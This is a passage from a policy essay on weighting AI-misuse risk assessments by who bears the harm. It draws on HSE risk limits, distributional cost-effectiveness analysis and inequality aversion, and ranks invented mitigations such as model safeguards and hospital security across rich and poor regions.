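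The switch changed the vulnerability values of more than half of all counties, and FEMA did not check how it affected their final risk scores. When GAO recommended such checks, the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, said it had already done a sensitivity analysis and planned no further updates. GAO replied that comparing the old and new vulnerability values was not the same as testing the final scores, and kept its recommendation. A county that lost its place in the ranking could not tell whether its risk had changed or only the data had.

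### Limits on the risk to one person

Weights and indices both feed into a total, and a total can always leave a few people in great danger if enough others benefit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers from work, guards against this with limits. It set them out in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*:

| | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Most that a worker should face | 1 in 1,000 |
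| Most that a member of the public should face | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low enough to need no further action as a rule | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Most for a single accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |

The first three figures are a person's chance of being killed. HSE treats all four as guidelines. Between the upper limits and one in a million, an employer must keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. Workers have a higher limit partly because they know about the danger and are paid for the job, while someone who lives next to a factory may have neither the knowledge nor the pay.

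HSE's figures cover only accidents, but a regulator could apply the same reasoning to attacks. Suppose 60 people live below a dam whose gates an intruder could open over the internet. Such an attack has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year and would kill half of them. Each of the country's 50 million people also has a 1 in 10 million risk of dying in some other kind of attack.

| | Village below the dam | Whole country |
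|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 60 | 50 million |
| Yearly risk to each person | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.015 | 5 |

By total deaths, the national threat is more than 300 times as large, so the village would count for very little in any ranking. Cost-benefit analysis wouldn't do much for the village either. If a life is worth £2 million, roughly the British figure, preventing the village's expected deaths is worth £30,000 a year. Disconnecting the gates and paying somebody £100,000 a year to work them by hand would therefore fail the test. However, the villagers' risk is two and a half times HSE's limit for the public, so the dam's owner would have to reduce it. The limit on large accidents would not apply, because the attack would kill too few people (30).

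The per-person limit doesn't depend on anyone's income, so it avoids the argument about η. For the same reason, it protects a rich household below the dam as much as a poor one. It also doesn't cover financial losses, so an attack that wiped out the villagers' savings but left them alive would not count.

A per-person limit does very little for rare catastrophes that could reach millions of people. The uneven pathogen release from the start had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, but each person in the poor region has a yearly risk of only about 1 in 2.1 million, which HSE would normally not act on. The release would exceed HSE's limit for large accidents, because it would kill far more than 50 people and is five times as likely as HSE allows for such an event. But it would exceed that limit by just as much if it harmed both regions equally, so the limit doesn't help identify who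 needs the masks.

HSE also meant 1 in 5,000 to apply to a single industrial site. If ten AI developers each kept the yearly chance of a catastrophe from their own models at 1 in 5,000, the combined yearly chance would be about 1 in 500. A regulator would have to set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, much as governments do with pollution caps.

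## Health equity analysis of screening and vaccination programmes

The World Bank's method leaves out deaths and injuries. Richard Cookson, Susan Griffin, Miqdad Asaria and other health economists developed distributional cost-effectiveness analysis for programmes that save lives. An ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis compares a programme's total health gain with its cost. The distributional kind also shows which groups gain that health and which lose health because the money is no longer available for other care.

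Both kinds measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or healthy years for short. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness that halves someone's quality of life counts as 0.5.

### How the method works

Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, explain the method in detail. An analyst has four main tasks:

1. Estimate how many healthy years people in each group can expect from birth. This covers the whole population, because anyone might lose care when the money goes elsewhere.
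2. Estimate how much health the programme adds in each group, allowing for who uses it.
3. Subtract the health each group loses to the programme's cost.
4. Compare both total health and inequality under each option.

The subtraction matters because the NHS has a fixed budget. Asaria and colleagues assume that for every £20,000 spent on one programme, patients elsewhere lose one healthy year. Bowel cancer screening for a million people costs about £72 million over their lifetimes, so other patients lose about 3,600 healthy years. If everyone shares the loss equally, a group with 10% of the population loses about 360 of those years. Asaria and colleagues admit that the equal split is a convenient assumption with no evidence behind it.

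The analyst also has to decide which differences in health are unfair. Women in England can expect more healthy years than men, for example. The analyst would remove this difference before measuring inequality only if they saw nothing unfair in it.

### Two reminders for bowel cancer screening

England's screening programme sends a test kit every two years to people aged 60 to 74, who post back samples for a laboratory to check. In the programme's early years, 61% of people invited in the least deprived areas took part, compared with 35% in the most deprived. Asaria, Griffin and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis of health care programmes*, compared two ways of raising those figures:

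- A universal reminder sends everyone a basic letter with their family doctor's endorsement. It costs £3.50 per person and raises participation by 6 percentage points.
- A targeted reminder sends a personal letter and an information pack to about half of the people invited. They live in the most deprived 40% of areas, or in areas with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent. It costs £7 per person and raises participation by 12 points.

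The two reminders therefore cost about the same to send and recruit about the same number of people. The costs and effects come from studies of similar letters. Asaria and colleagues assumed that every group receiving a letter responds equally well, which favours the targeted reminder if people in deprived areas are harder to persuade.

They then followed a model population of one million 30-year-olds through life, divided into 20 groups by sex, deprivation and local ethnic mix.

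| | Healthy years gained, after subtracting losses elsewhere | Gap between the healthiest and least healthy fifths |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 10.986 years |
| Screening without a reminder | 40,372 | 11.031 years |
| Screening with the targeted reminder | 41,581 | 11.027 years |
| Screening with the universal reminder | 42,642 | 11.033 years |

The universal reminder produces 1,061 more healthy years than the targeted one, or about nine hours per person. Only 278 of those years come from better health among the people screened. The other 783 come from bowel cancer costs being £15.7 million higher with the targeted reminder, although Asaria and colleagues designed the letters to cost about the same. A fairly small error in the cost estimates could therefore remove most of the universal reminder's advantage.

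Screening widens the gap between the healthiest and least healthy fifths of the population by 16 days, because healthier people take part more often and tend to live longer after doctors catch a cancer early. The universal reminder adds about one day to the gap, and the targeted one takes about one day off. Screening improves health in every fifth, but an analyst who considered only the gap would have to recommend abolishing it. The analyst therefore needs a measure that counts both total health and inequality.

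### The Atkinson formula

The economist Anthony Atkinson published such a measure for incomes in 1970, and health economists use the same formula for healthy years:

*h*ₑ = [(*h*₁^(1−ε) + *h*₂^(1−ε) + … + *h*ₙ^(1−ε)) ÷ *n*]^(1 ÷ (1−ε))

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the healthy years that each of *n* people can expect, and ε (epsilon), the inequality aversion parameter, measures how much someone dislikes inequality. When ε is 1, an analyst uses the geometric mean instead. The result, *h*ₑ, is the equally distributed equivalent. If everyone had *h*ₑ healthy years, the outcome would be as good as the actual, unequal one.

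If two groups of equal size have 60 and 70 healthy years per person, *h*ₑ is the average, 65, when ε is 0. When ε is 10, *h*ₑ is 63.2, so a person with that much aversion would give up an average of 1.8 healthy years per person to make the groups equal.

Now suppose a health service can afford one of two programmes for these groups:

| | Group with 60 years | Group with 70 years | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
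| Option U | +0.2 | +0.6 | 0.4 |
| Option T | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.3 |

For small changes like these, the formula amounts to giving each healthy year in the worse-off group a weight *w*, with a weight of 1 for the other group:

*w* = (70 ÷ 60)^ε

This has the same form as the equity weight for income. Option T is better when its weighted gains are larger:

0.5*w* + 0.1 > 0.2*w* + 0.6

That requires *w* to be more than 5/3, and therefore

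ε > ln(5/3) ÷ ln(7/6) ≈ 3.3

The full formula gives almost the same answer, 3.33. Below that point, the extra total health from U outweighs the extra help for the less healthy group, and above it the reverse is true.

In Asaria and colleagues' analysis of screening reminders, the best option switches from the universal to the targeted reminder at an inequality aversion (ε) of about 8, but this depends on who bears the lost health. At an ε of 7, the universal reminder is best if everyone shares the loss equally, the targeted reminder is best if the healthiest group bears all of it, and sending no reminder is best if the least healthy group does. An analyst who considers the differences between deprived and well-off areas fair would choose the universal reminder at every level of aversion tested.

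### How much inequality the public would accept

Researchers have tried to find a suitable value of ε by surveying the public. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (2016), Robson, Asaria and colleagues told people that the richest fifth of the population could expect 74 healthy years and the poorest fifth 62. Respondents then chose between two programmes in each of seven questions. Programme A always gave the rich 7 more years and the poor 3. Programme B always gave the rich 3 more years. It gave the poor 8 more at first, and less in each new question. A respondent who still chose B when it gave the poor only 5 years was giving up two years of total health for a more equal result. The point at which a person switched from B to A gives that person's ε.

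The median in England was 10.95, which means valuing a healthy year for the poorest fifth about seven times as much as one for the richest fifth. Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, used nearly the same questions and found a median of 9.1. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, report the most recent Dutch figures, a lower median of 5.36 and a weight of 2.6.

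*Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti, 2023) used a different method in Britain. Participants used sliders to divide a budget among three imaginary people, some of whom gained more health from each unit than others. Each participant made many such decisions, so the researchers could allow for careless mistakes. The median ε was only 3.2.

| Survey | People in the main analysis | Median ε | Better option in the example | Better screening reminder |
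|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, with sliders | 337 | 3.2 | U, very narrowly | Universal |
| Netherlands | 472 | 5.36 | T | Universal |
| United States | 440 | 9.1 | T | Targeted |
| England | 244 | 10.95 | T | Targeted |

The reminder England should send therefore depends on the choice of survey. Even the slider experiment gives no firm answer in the invented example, because when the researchers estimate priority for poor people at the same time, the median rises to 3.5, just past the point where the preferred reminder changes.

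The high American and English figures may partly reflect hurried answers. In the American survey, 30% of the people in the main analysis chose Programme A every time and 35% chose B every time, even when B gave both the rich and the poor less than A did. Some who always chose B may sincerely believe that equality is worth that loss, but clicking the same programme every time is also the easiest way to answer. Among the 104 people who took longest, the median ε was about 4.5, half the overall figure. Shimamoto and colleagues also discarded more than half of all responses because they followed no consistent pattern.

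The Dutch survey tested whether people understood the charts and questions. Of the people who did badly on these tests but still gave consistent answers, 20% chose B every time, compared with 5% of those who did well. But older, poorer and less educated people failed more often, so strict tests can remove many of the people whose health is at issue. Robson and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and education but could not correct for differences they had not measured.

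The Dutch researchers also asked the questions twice, first about two anonymous groups and then about the richest and poorest fifths. About half of the people whose answers they could compare made the same choices both times, 31% did more for the group once they knew it was poor, and 18% did less. For the half who made the same choices, the poorest fifth deserves priority because its health is worse. An assessor who added an income weight to a health weight would count a disadvantage that these people had already taken into account.

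These values of ε are much larger than the η of 1.3 to 1.5 in the income weights, but they apply to much smaller gaps. The richest fifth in England has 1.2 times as many healthy years as the poorest, while income per head in Costa Rica is about 20 times Liberia's. Mistakenly using the English ε of 10.95 in the income formula would make a dollar lost in Liberia count more than 100 trillion times as much as one lost in Costa Rica.

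Specialists at a 2024 workshop agreed that broad categories of aversion are more reliable than exact values, according to *Strengthening Methods and International Evidence on Health Inequality Aversion* (2026). *A Threshold Inequality Aversion Parameter Approach to Interpret Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Results*, by Pandya, Zhu and colleagues, recommends reporting the value of ε at which the better option changes. Analysts can do the same with η. A threshold of 1 would favour the more equal option under all four surveys, and a threshold of 40 would favour the option with more total health. This method works best with two options, because with three or more, the option with the lowest threshold is not always the best.

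### Official use in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost. In its *Support document*, NICE tells drug companies to show the health gained and lost in each fifth of the population, ranked by deprivation, but not to weight these results with an inequality aversion parameter. A committee then judges whether the difference justifies paying more for the drug. Companies must also show how the results change if the most deprived fifth bears 22% or 24% of the health lost elsewhere instead of 20%.

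Few companies have used the method since NICE adopted these rules in May 2025. By July 2026 NICE had published its deliberations on only two submissions that used it, according to *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026). The committee accepted that a cervical cancer treatment could reduce inequality, because the disease is more common and kills more people in deprived areas. It decided that a drug for advanced biliary tract cancer would make almost no difference, partly because so few patients would receive it. NICE expects companies to use the method only in exceptional cases, because it takes so much data and work.

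Because submission is voluntary, a company can choose not to submit when the results would be unflattering. The published research may have a similar bias. Cookson, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age*, cite a review of 54 studies of health programmes and equity, of which 78% found a favourable effect on equity and only 6% an unfavourable one. AI developers would also have an incentive to withhold unfavourable results if they could choose whether to publish a distributional analysis.

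### COVID-19 vaccines and social vulnerability

In early 2021 governments had to decide who in their own countries would get scarce vaccine doses and how many doses to share with other countries. American officials could identify disadvantaged areas with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's social vulnerability index, which combines 15 indicators. Hughes, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *County-Level COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage and Social Vulnerability*, found that by 1 March about 14% of people in the most vulnerable counties had received a dose, compared with about 16% in the least vulnerable. That month California began reserving 40% of its doses for the most disadvantaged quarter of its neighbourhoods.

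Reserving doses in this way can lead to more deaths, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people and disadvantaged communities are often younger. *Retrospective Analysis of Equity-Based Optimization for COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation* examines this conflict using a model of the epidemic in Oregon. The researchers divided people by age and race, using race as a rough proxy for access to health care and type of work. They looked for the allocation that would prevent the most deaths and the one that would leave the least inequality between white people and everyone else.

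With enough vaccine for 10% of the population, preventing the most deaths conflicted with reducing inequality. Deaths were lowest when vaccines went to older people, who were mostly white. Vaccinating younger people from other racial groups reduced inequality but led to more deaths overall. The conflict was weaker with enough vaccine for 20% of the population, and at 30% an allocation could do well on both goals. The additional deaths were therefore largely a result of scarcity in the first weeks.

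It also depends on whether officials use vulnerability to replace age or to choose among people of similar age. Here are invented figures for 10,000 doses of a vaccine that prevents 90% of deaths:

| Who gets the 10,000 doses | Deaths without the vaccine | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| People over 75 in well-off areas | 60 | 54 |
| People over 75 in deprived areas | 100 | 90 |
| Workers aged 45 to 64 in deprived areas | 10 | 9 |

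Moving the doses from old people in well-off areas to old people in deprived areas saves 36 more lives and reduces inequality. Moving them to the workers instead results in 45 more deaths. Counting healthy years instead of deaths narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it. If an old person who dies loses 8 healthy years and a worker loses 30, the doses save 432 healthy years among the old people in well-off areas and 270 among the workers. These figures exclude infections passed on to others. Vaccinating people who meet the public all day could also protect older people at home, if the vaccine reduces transmission enough.

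New Hampshire's advisers first adopted four criteria for allocating COVID-19 vaccines: a person's risk of catching the virus, of becoming severely ill or dying, of passing it on, and of harming society by their absence. State officials then reduced the list to the risk of illness and death, according to *Ensuring Equitable COVID-19 Vaccine Allocation in New Hampshire*. The change probably gave more weight to age and existing illness, and less to crowded workplaces.

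### Data for rare AI-enabled events

An assessor who wanted to apply the method to AI misuse would need the same information as the screening researchers, plus the chance that the event happens at all. Much of it exists for common diseases. Premji, Walker and colleagues, for instance, used routinely collected data for their 2025 analysis of England's screening programme for aortic aneurysms. For AI-enabled attacks, the data are much patchier:

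| What the method needs | Pathogen made with AI help | Cyberattack made with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's health beforehand | Available by country, and by income or area in some countries | The same |
| Harm to each group | Scenarios based on past pandemics | Some hospital records, almost none from poor countries |
| How well a protection works for each group | Past vaccine uptake, but nothing specific to a new disease | Little evidence on who installs updates in time |
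| Health each group loses to the cost | Estimates for some public health budgets | Often no estimate, because companies and utilities pay |
| Chance of the event | Estimates that differ by factors of hundreds | Even less certain for attacks meant to cause mass harm |

Uncertainty about an event's probability matters less when an assessor compares two protections against that same event. In the uneven pathogen release described at the start, a stockpile of masks would save 4.75 expected lives a year in the poor region or 0.25 in the rich one. If each life saved is worth 20 healthy years, the stockpile would save 95 healthy years annually in the poor region or 5 in the rich one. At £20,000 per healthy year, the poor region's stockpile is worth buying if it costs less than £1.9 million a year. If the release is ten times less likely, that limit falls to £190,000, but the poor region still gains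 19 times as much as the rich one. When two protections guard against different events, such as masks against a pathogen and backups against a cyberattack, the assessor needs to know how much more likely one event is than the other.

The health lost as a result of running AI classifiers is harder to estimate than the equivalent loss in the screening study. Asaria and colleagues designed the method for programmes that take money from a health budget and produce only health. When Anthropic pays for classifiers, no NHS patient loses an operation. The company's shareholders or customers bear the expense, and biologists may be harmed too if the classifiers block their legitimate questions. If their research would have led to a medicine, some patients also lose health, but nobody can identify them.

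Like the income weight, a fixed health weight works only for small losses, and a catastrophe could cause losses too large for it. With an ε of 5.36, a healthy year for people who expect 60 of them counts 2.3 times as much as one for people who expect 70. If a pandemic cut the first group to 50 and left the second unchanged, the weight would rise to about 6. An assessor would then have to apply the Atkinson formula to the whole distribution, both before the pandemic and as expected after it.

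Applying the formula between countries is harder still, because all four surveys asked about people within one population. A Dutch person who would give up some total health to help the poorest fifth of the Netherlands might give up more to help people in Liberia, because their health is worse, or less, because they are foreigners.

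## Four mitigations ranked with and without distributional weights

Weights for income or health matter in practice only if they change what gets funded. Suppose an international fund has to choose among four equally expensive protections against AI misuse. It serves a rich region and a poor one with a twentieth of the income per head.

- A, model safeguards: AI developers block dangerous requests and vet their users.
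- B, large-firm security: big companies find and repair flaws in their own software, as the partners in Project Glasswing do.
- C, hospital security: hospitals in the poor region get staff who install updates and keep backups.
- D, respirators: the rich region stockpiles reusable masks for essential workers.

This table gives the expected harm each measure prevents in a year. Every figure is invented.

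| | Deaths, rich region | Deaths, poor region | Money losses, rich region | Money losses, poor region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Model safeguards | 40 | 160 | $500m | $100m |
| B. Large-firm security | 5 | 5 | $900m | $50m |
| C. Hospital security | 0 | 30 | 0 | $150m |
| D. Respirators | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Three rankings

To compare the measures, the fund has to put a money value on each death and add the other losses. It could value a life at $10 million in the rich region and $0.2 million in the poor one, roughly in line with what people in each region could pay to reduce their own risk. For model safeguards, in millions of dollars, this gives

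40 × 10 + 160 × 0.2 + 500 + 100 = 1,032

The assessment could instead value every life at $2 million. Or it could do that and also weight money losses in the poor region by 20, the simple equity weight for people with a twentieth of the reference income when η is 1.

| | Lives valued by region | Every life at $2m | Every life at $2m, weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Model safeguards | 1,032 | 1,000 | 2,900 |
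| B. Large-firm security | 1,001 | 970 | 1,920 |
| C. Hospital security | 156 | 210 | 3,060 |
| D. Respirators | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Order | A, B, D, C | A, B, C, D | C, A, B, D |

If the fund can afford two measures, it buys model safeguards and large-firm security under both unweighted valuations. With the distributional weight, hospital security replaces large-firm security. If the fund can afford three, valuing lives equally is enough to move money from respirators in the rich region to hospital security in the poor one. Model safeguards rank in the top two under every valuation, so the choice of valuation mainly affects which downstream measures get funded, and where.

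The fund can also work out how large the weight has to be. With a weight of *w* and every life at $2 million, the values are:

- Model safeguards: 900 + 100*w*
- Large-firm security: 920 + 50*w*
- Hospital security: 60 + 150*w*

Hospital security ranks above large-firm security when *w* is above 8.6, and above model safeguards when *w* is above 16.8. With a twentyfold income gap, those weights correspond to an η of about 0.72 and 0.94. The British Treasury's η of 1.3 gives a weight of 49, which ranks hospital security above both.

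Hospital security ranks above respirators partly because each life is valued at $2 million. Respirators save 100 lives and hospital security saves only 30, but hospital security also prevents $150 million of losses. Without the income weight, respirators rank higher once a life is valued at more than about $2.14 million. Valuing lives equally therefore doesn't always favour the poor region.

The weighted ranking has a similar weakness. A weight of 20 expresses losses in rich-region dollars, and people in the rich region value their lives at $10 million, so for consistency the fund should arguably use that value for everyone. Model safeguards then come first with 4,500, followed by hospital security with 3,300, large-firm security with 2,000 and respirators with 1,000. Hospital security would need a weight above 44 to come first, which the Treasury's η would just provide. The case for funding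 it second is much stronger, because it would pass large-firm security at a weight of only 7.

### When model safeguards would fall

When lives are valued by region, model safeguards, large-firm security and respirators are almost tied, and the safeguards would drop to third if they worked 4% less well than expected. When lives are valued equally and no distributional weight is applied, the safeguards would have to lose 79% of their effect to fall out of the top two. With the weight of 20, they would have to lose 34%.

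A third of the protection could be lost if attackers can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes developers' ability to prevent misuse of these models as "almost none", because others can retrain them for malicious purposes. It calls that ability "currently insufficient" even for models that companies keep to themselves. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace. The size of the loss depends on how capable the best downloadable model is, because an attacker who needs the strongest model gains little from a weaker one.

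Safeguards can also work less well in one region than in the other. They protect less well in some languages, and the United Nations panel points out that they may not fit local habits. A scam in East Africa, for example, might involve mobile money and a local language. If model safeguards prevented only half as much harm in the poor region as the fund assumed, they would fall to third both with lives valued by region and with the weight of 20. With equal lives and no weight, they would fall to second, and repairing them would be worth $210 million a year, the same as hospital security.

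The other measures could also be worth more than the table shows. Anthropic points out in its June proposals that preparations against biological attack also protect people in natural outbreaks. If the respirators prevented another 100 deaths a year in such outbreaks, they would move up to first place when lives are valued by region, and to third when lives are valued equally and no weight is applied. Hospital security staff would also stop ordinary ransomware. An assessment that counts only AI misuse will therefore tend to undervalue downstream measures relative to blocking dangerous requests, which does nothing about a natural pandemic.

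Equal costs are the least realistic assumption. A security technician in the poor region would probably earn far less than one in the rich region. With lives valued equally and no distributional weight, hospital security prevents more harm per dollar than large-firm security if it costs less than about 22% as much. A planner who dislikes equity weights might therefore still choose the hospitals after accounting for salaries.

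### Extinction risks

People who worry mainly about human extinction could object that dividing the harm by region adds nothing when everyone dies. Suppose model safeguards also cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, worth $16 billion at $2 million each. The safeguards would then rank first at any weight below about 337. The other three would keep their order because none of them affects extinction, and the fund would still have to choose between the hospitals and the large firms.

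A funder could instead spend its whole budget on safeguards. That makes sense only if extra spending keeps improving safety, and AI companies already pay for most safeguards. A health ministry or an aid agency can hire technicians, but it can't do much to improve a company's filters.

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Singh and Vale argue that whether a threat is existential depends not only on the hazard but also on exposure and vulnerability, which differ between North and South. This is persuasive for disasters short of extinction, since the same attack could end one society and only damage another. They also claim that the military, economic and environmental harms of present-day AI in the South already equal the feared catastrophes in magnitude, citing examples such as drone strikes, electronic waste and lost call-centre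 jobs. These harms are serious, but Singh and Vale give no estimate that puts them close to human extinction in scale.

### Safeguards that protect everyone

Upstream safeguards already help the poor. In the example, 160 of the 200 lives they save are in the poor region. A government there that valued each of its citizens' lives at $2 million, and ignored everyone else's, would rank model safeguards above security staff for its own hospitals. Anyone who cares about poor countries should therefore want good safeguards, whether or not they support distributional weights.

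However, this doesn't help the fund choose its second measure. It also assumes that developers will keep the safeguards strict, but they decide how strict to be partly by judging how well society can cope, as Google does for cyberattacks.

*Will AI Resilience Protect Developing Nations*, a LessWrong post, supports building resilience but argues that resilience in the countries that develop AI doesn't justify incautious release, because most poorer countries can't adapt as fast. They often lack security specialists, reliable hospitals and officials with contacts at AI companies. If an attack brought down the power grid in a place with few electrical engineers, repairs could take much longer.

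The author considers several ways poorer countries might catch up. Some protections are easy to copy, as airports around the world copied security procedures after the attacks of September 2001. Countries could buy others, but this might leave them dependent on foreign suppliers. The author doubts that copying or buying protections would be enough against the worst attacks, because most protections need institutions and infrastructure that take years to build. One suggestion is that developers commit to strengthening the places where they deploy their models.

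The post calls its claims tentative and warns against treating India and the Democratic Republic of Congo as one "developing world". It also acknowledges that some very vulnerable places may have few people with the skills to misuse a model, though that offers little protection from an attacker abroad. The United Nations panel broadly agrees with the post that limited local resilience makes the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse, but states this with more confidence.

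If a model's remaining risk is acceptable only because most organisations will install updates within a month, the developer should know before release which ones won't. It could then delay the release or pay for help where updates are slowest.

### Uncertain probabilities

Nobody knows how likely an AI-enabled catastrophe is. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% on average, with a margin of error from 16.9% to 26.4%. That range covers only the uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, so the real probability could lie far outside it.

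This objection applies to the total as much as to its division. As with the mask stockpiles, when two measures guard against the same event, its probability doesn't affect their ranking. Hospital security passes large-firm security at a weight of 8.6, however likely cyberattacks are.

For measures against different events, the fund can test its choice against several possible futures. Ziosi and colleagues describe this method, Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, though they say that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. Suppose that respirators prevent deaths only from pathogens, and that model safeguards prevent deaths from pathogens and money losses from cyberattacks. With every life at $2 million, the orders are:

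| | No weight | Weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | A, B, C, D | C, A, B, D |
| Cyberattacks ten times less likely | A, D, B, C | A, C, D, B |
| Pathogens ten times less likely | B, A, C, D | C, A, B, D |

Model safeguards rank in the top two in all six cases. Hospital security ranks in the top two in every weighted case but in none of the unweighted ones, so its ranking depends more on the choice of weight than on a tenfold error in either probability.

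Errors in the regional figures are more worrying. There are so few records from poor countries that the 30 deaths and $150 million would have to be guesses. At a weight of 20, hospital security still ranks above large-firm security if it achieves at least 63% of what the fund expects, but not if it achieves half. Publishing a single precise number for the poor region would hide how much the ranking depends on that guess. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk standards don't require a single number. The standards allow several measures or a verbal scale, and warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision.

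### Who may choose the weights

A company that chose a weight of 20 over a weight of 8 would be deciding whether hospitals or large firms came first, though nobody elected it to make that decision. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the American regulator, not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. They also mention proposals to consult the public on such criteria, for example through panels drawn from different groups. AI developers, by contrast, still define their own risk thresholds without standardized evaluation or outside verification, according to the United Nations panel.

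An unweighted sum is also a choice about how much each person's losses count, but asking the same company for a better number would be an odd fix. A public body should make that choice.

If the rich region's government counted only its own residents and valued each life at $10 million, it would rank respirators first, large-firm security second and model safeguards third. Hospital security would be worth nothing to it. The poor region's government would put model safeguards and hospital security at the top, in an order that depends on how it values a life. Each would be acting within its mandate, but neither has a mandate to decide for both regions. Poor countries also have little influence on any joint decision. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

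A developer can avoid making the choice by publishing the harm prevented in each region and, as with η and ε, the weights at which the order changes. A minister who thinks a lost dollar matters five times as much in the poor region can then see that large-firm security should come before the hospitals, while one who thinks it matters ten times as much can see that the hospitals should come first. If they still disagree about the order, they can see that the weight is the reason.

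### Vulnerability maps and attackers

A detailed account of who is vulnerable would interest criminals. A table of hospitals running an unsupported operating system, or ministries without backups, would be close to a target list, and a capable AI model could turn it into attacks faster than the hospitals could respond.

Anthropic's proposals would let developers remove information from public documents if disclosing it would "materially compromise public safety", but require them to state the nature of what they removed. An independent evaluator would read the complete version and publish a judgement on whether the removals were appropriate. The same rule could keep a detailed map of vulnerable hospitals private while an evaluator checked that the regional summary matched it. The evaluator's copy would need strong protection because it would be especially useful to an intruder.

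Broad figures carry less risk, and some organisations already publish them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, scores 24 countries on 22 indicators of how ready they are to govern AI and groups them by income. High-income countries are better prepared overall, while upper-middle-income countries are at much the same level as the poorer ones. The paper also publishes specific weaknesses. For instance, fewer than 30% of the countries have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

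That is a useful precedent for the format but a weak test of the danger, because an attacker gains little from knowing that a country has no reporting rule and would gain more from knowing how many of its hospitals can restore their files. Even so, criminals hardly need a published table to learn that poor hospitals often have weak security. The danger comes from names, software versions and network addresses, which a regional table can leave out. If a region contained only one country with one national health record, even an average would describe a particular target, so the publisher should combine that region with others.

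### Reporting without weights

The least demanding change would be to print exposure and vulnerability by region beside the total, without weights. Anthropic proposes that every risk report should cover a model's capabilities, the threat models, the safeguards and the risk that remains. Its list doesn't include a regional breakdown. But it does say that outsiders should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk from the public information, and a short table would let them do the same for its distribution. Here is what an entry might look like for an attack that erases hospital records, again with invented figures:

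| | Rich region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: patients whose hospitals keep records on a network | 900 million | 100 million |
| Vulnerability: share whose hospital couldn't restore the records within a week | 20% | 80% |
| Patients without records after a week, if every hospital were hit | 180 million | 80 million |
| Quality of the evidence | Surveys and past incidents | A few interviews |

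More patients would lose their records in the rich region, because more hospitals there have computer networks. But after an attack on their hospital, patients in the poor region would be four times as likely to be without records a week later. The total of 260 million is therefore not enough to decide which region to help first. Someone trying to reduce that total would start with the rich region's hospitals, unless help was much cheaper in the poor region, while someone trying to protect the people at greatest individual risk after an attack would start with the poor region's.

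One body could estimate these exposure and vulnerability figures for all developers, because whether a hospital has backups doesn't depend on whose model an attacker uses. Each developer would then add only an estimate of how much its own model helps an attacker, which is what it knows best. A shared table would also stop each company from choosing regional groupings that made its own models look better. The UN panel might be suited to the work because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

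*AI Harmonics (2025)* proposes a risk assessment that uses records of past AI incidents to measure how concentrated harm is among groups of stakeholders. A concentration score could be useful for common harms such as fraud. But for mass-casualty attacks there are few incidents to count, and a health ministry couldn't learn from a score alone which group needed help. Incident databases also give limited visibility into places with fewer resources, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

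A regional table would have many gaps at first because, according to the United Nations panel, evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. A cell marked "not known" would still show that the total relies on a guess for that region. If the poor region's row stayed empty year after year, an evaluator or a journalist could ask why nobody had contacted the hospitals there.

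Even a full table would cover only part of what worries people in poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that many of the harms Africans experience come from ordinary AI systems in the hands of weak institutions, and that risk "does not reside in code alone". A vulnerability row would bring those institutions into a misuse assessment, but the assessment would still leave out a welfare office whose software wrongly cuts off payments, because that harm involves no attacker.
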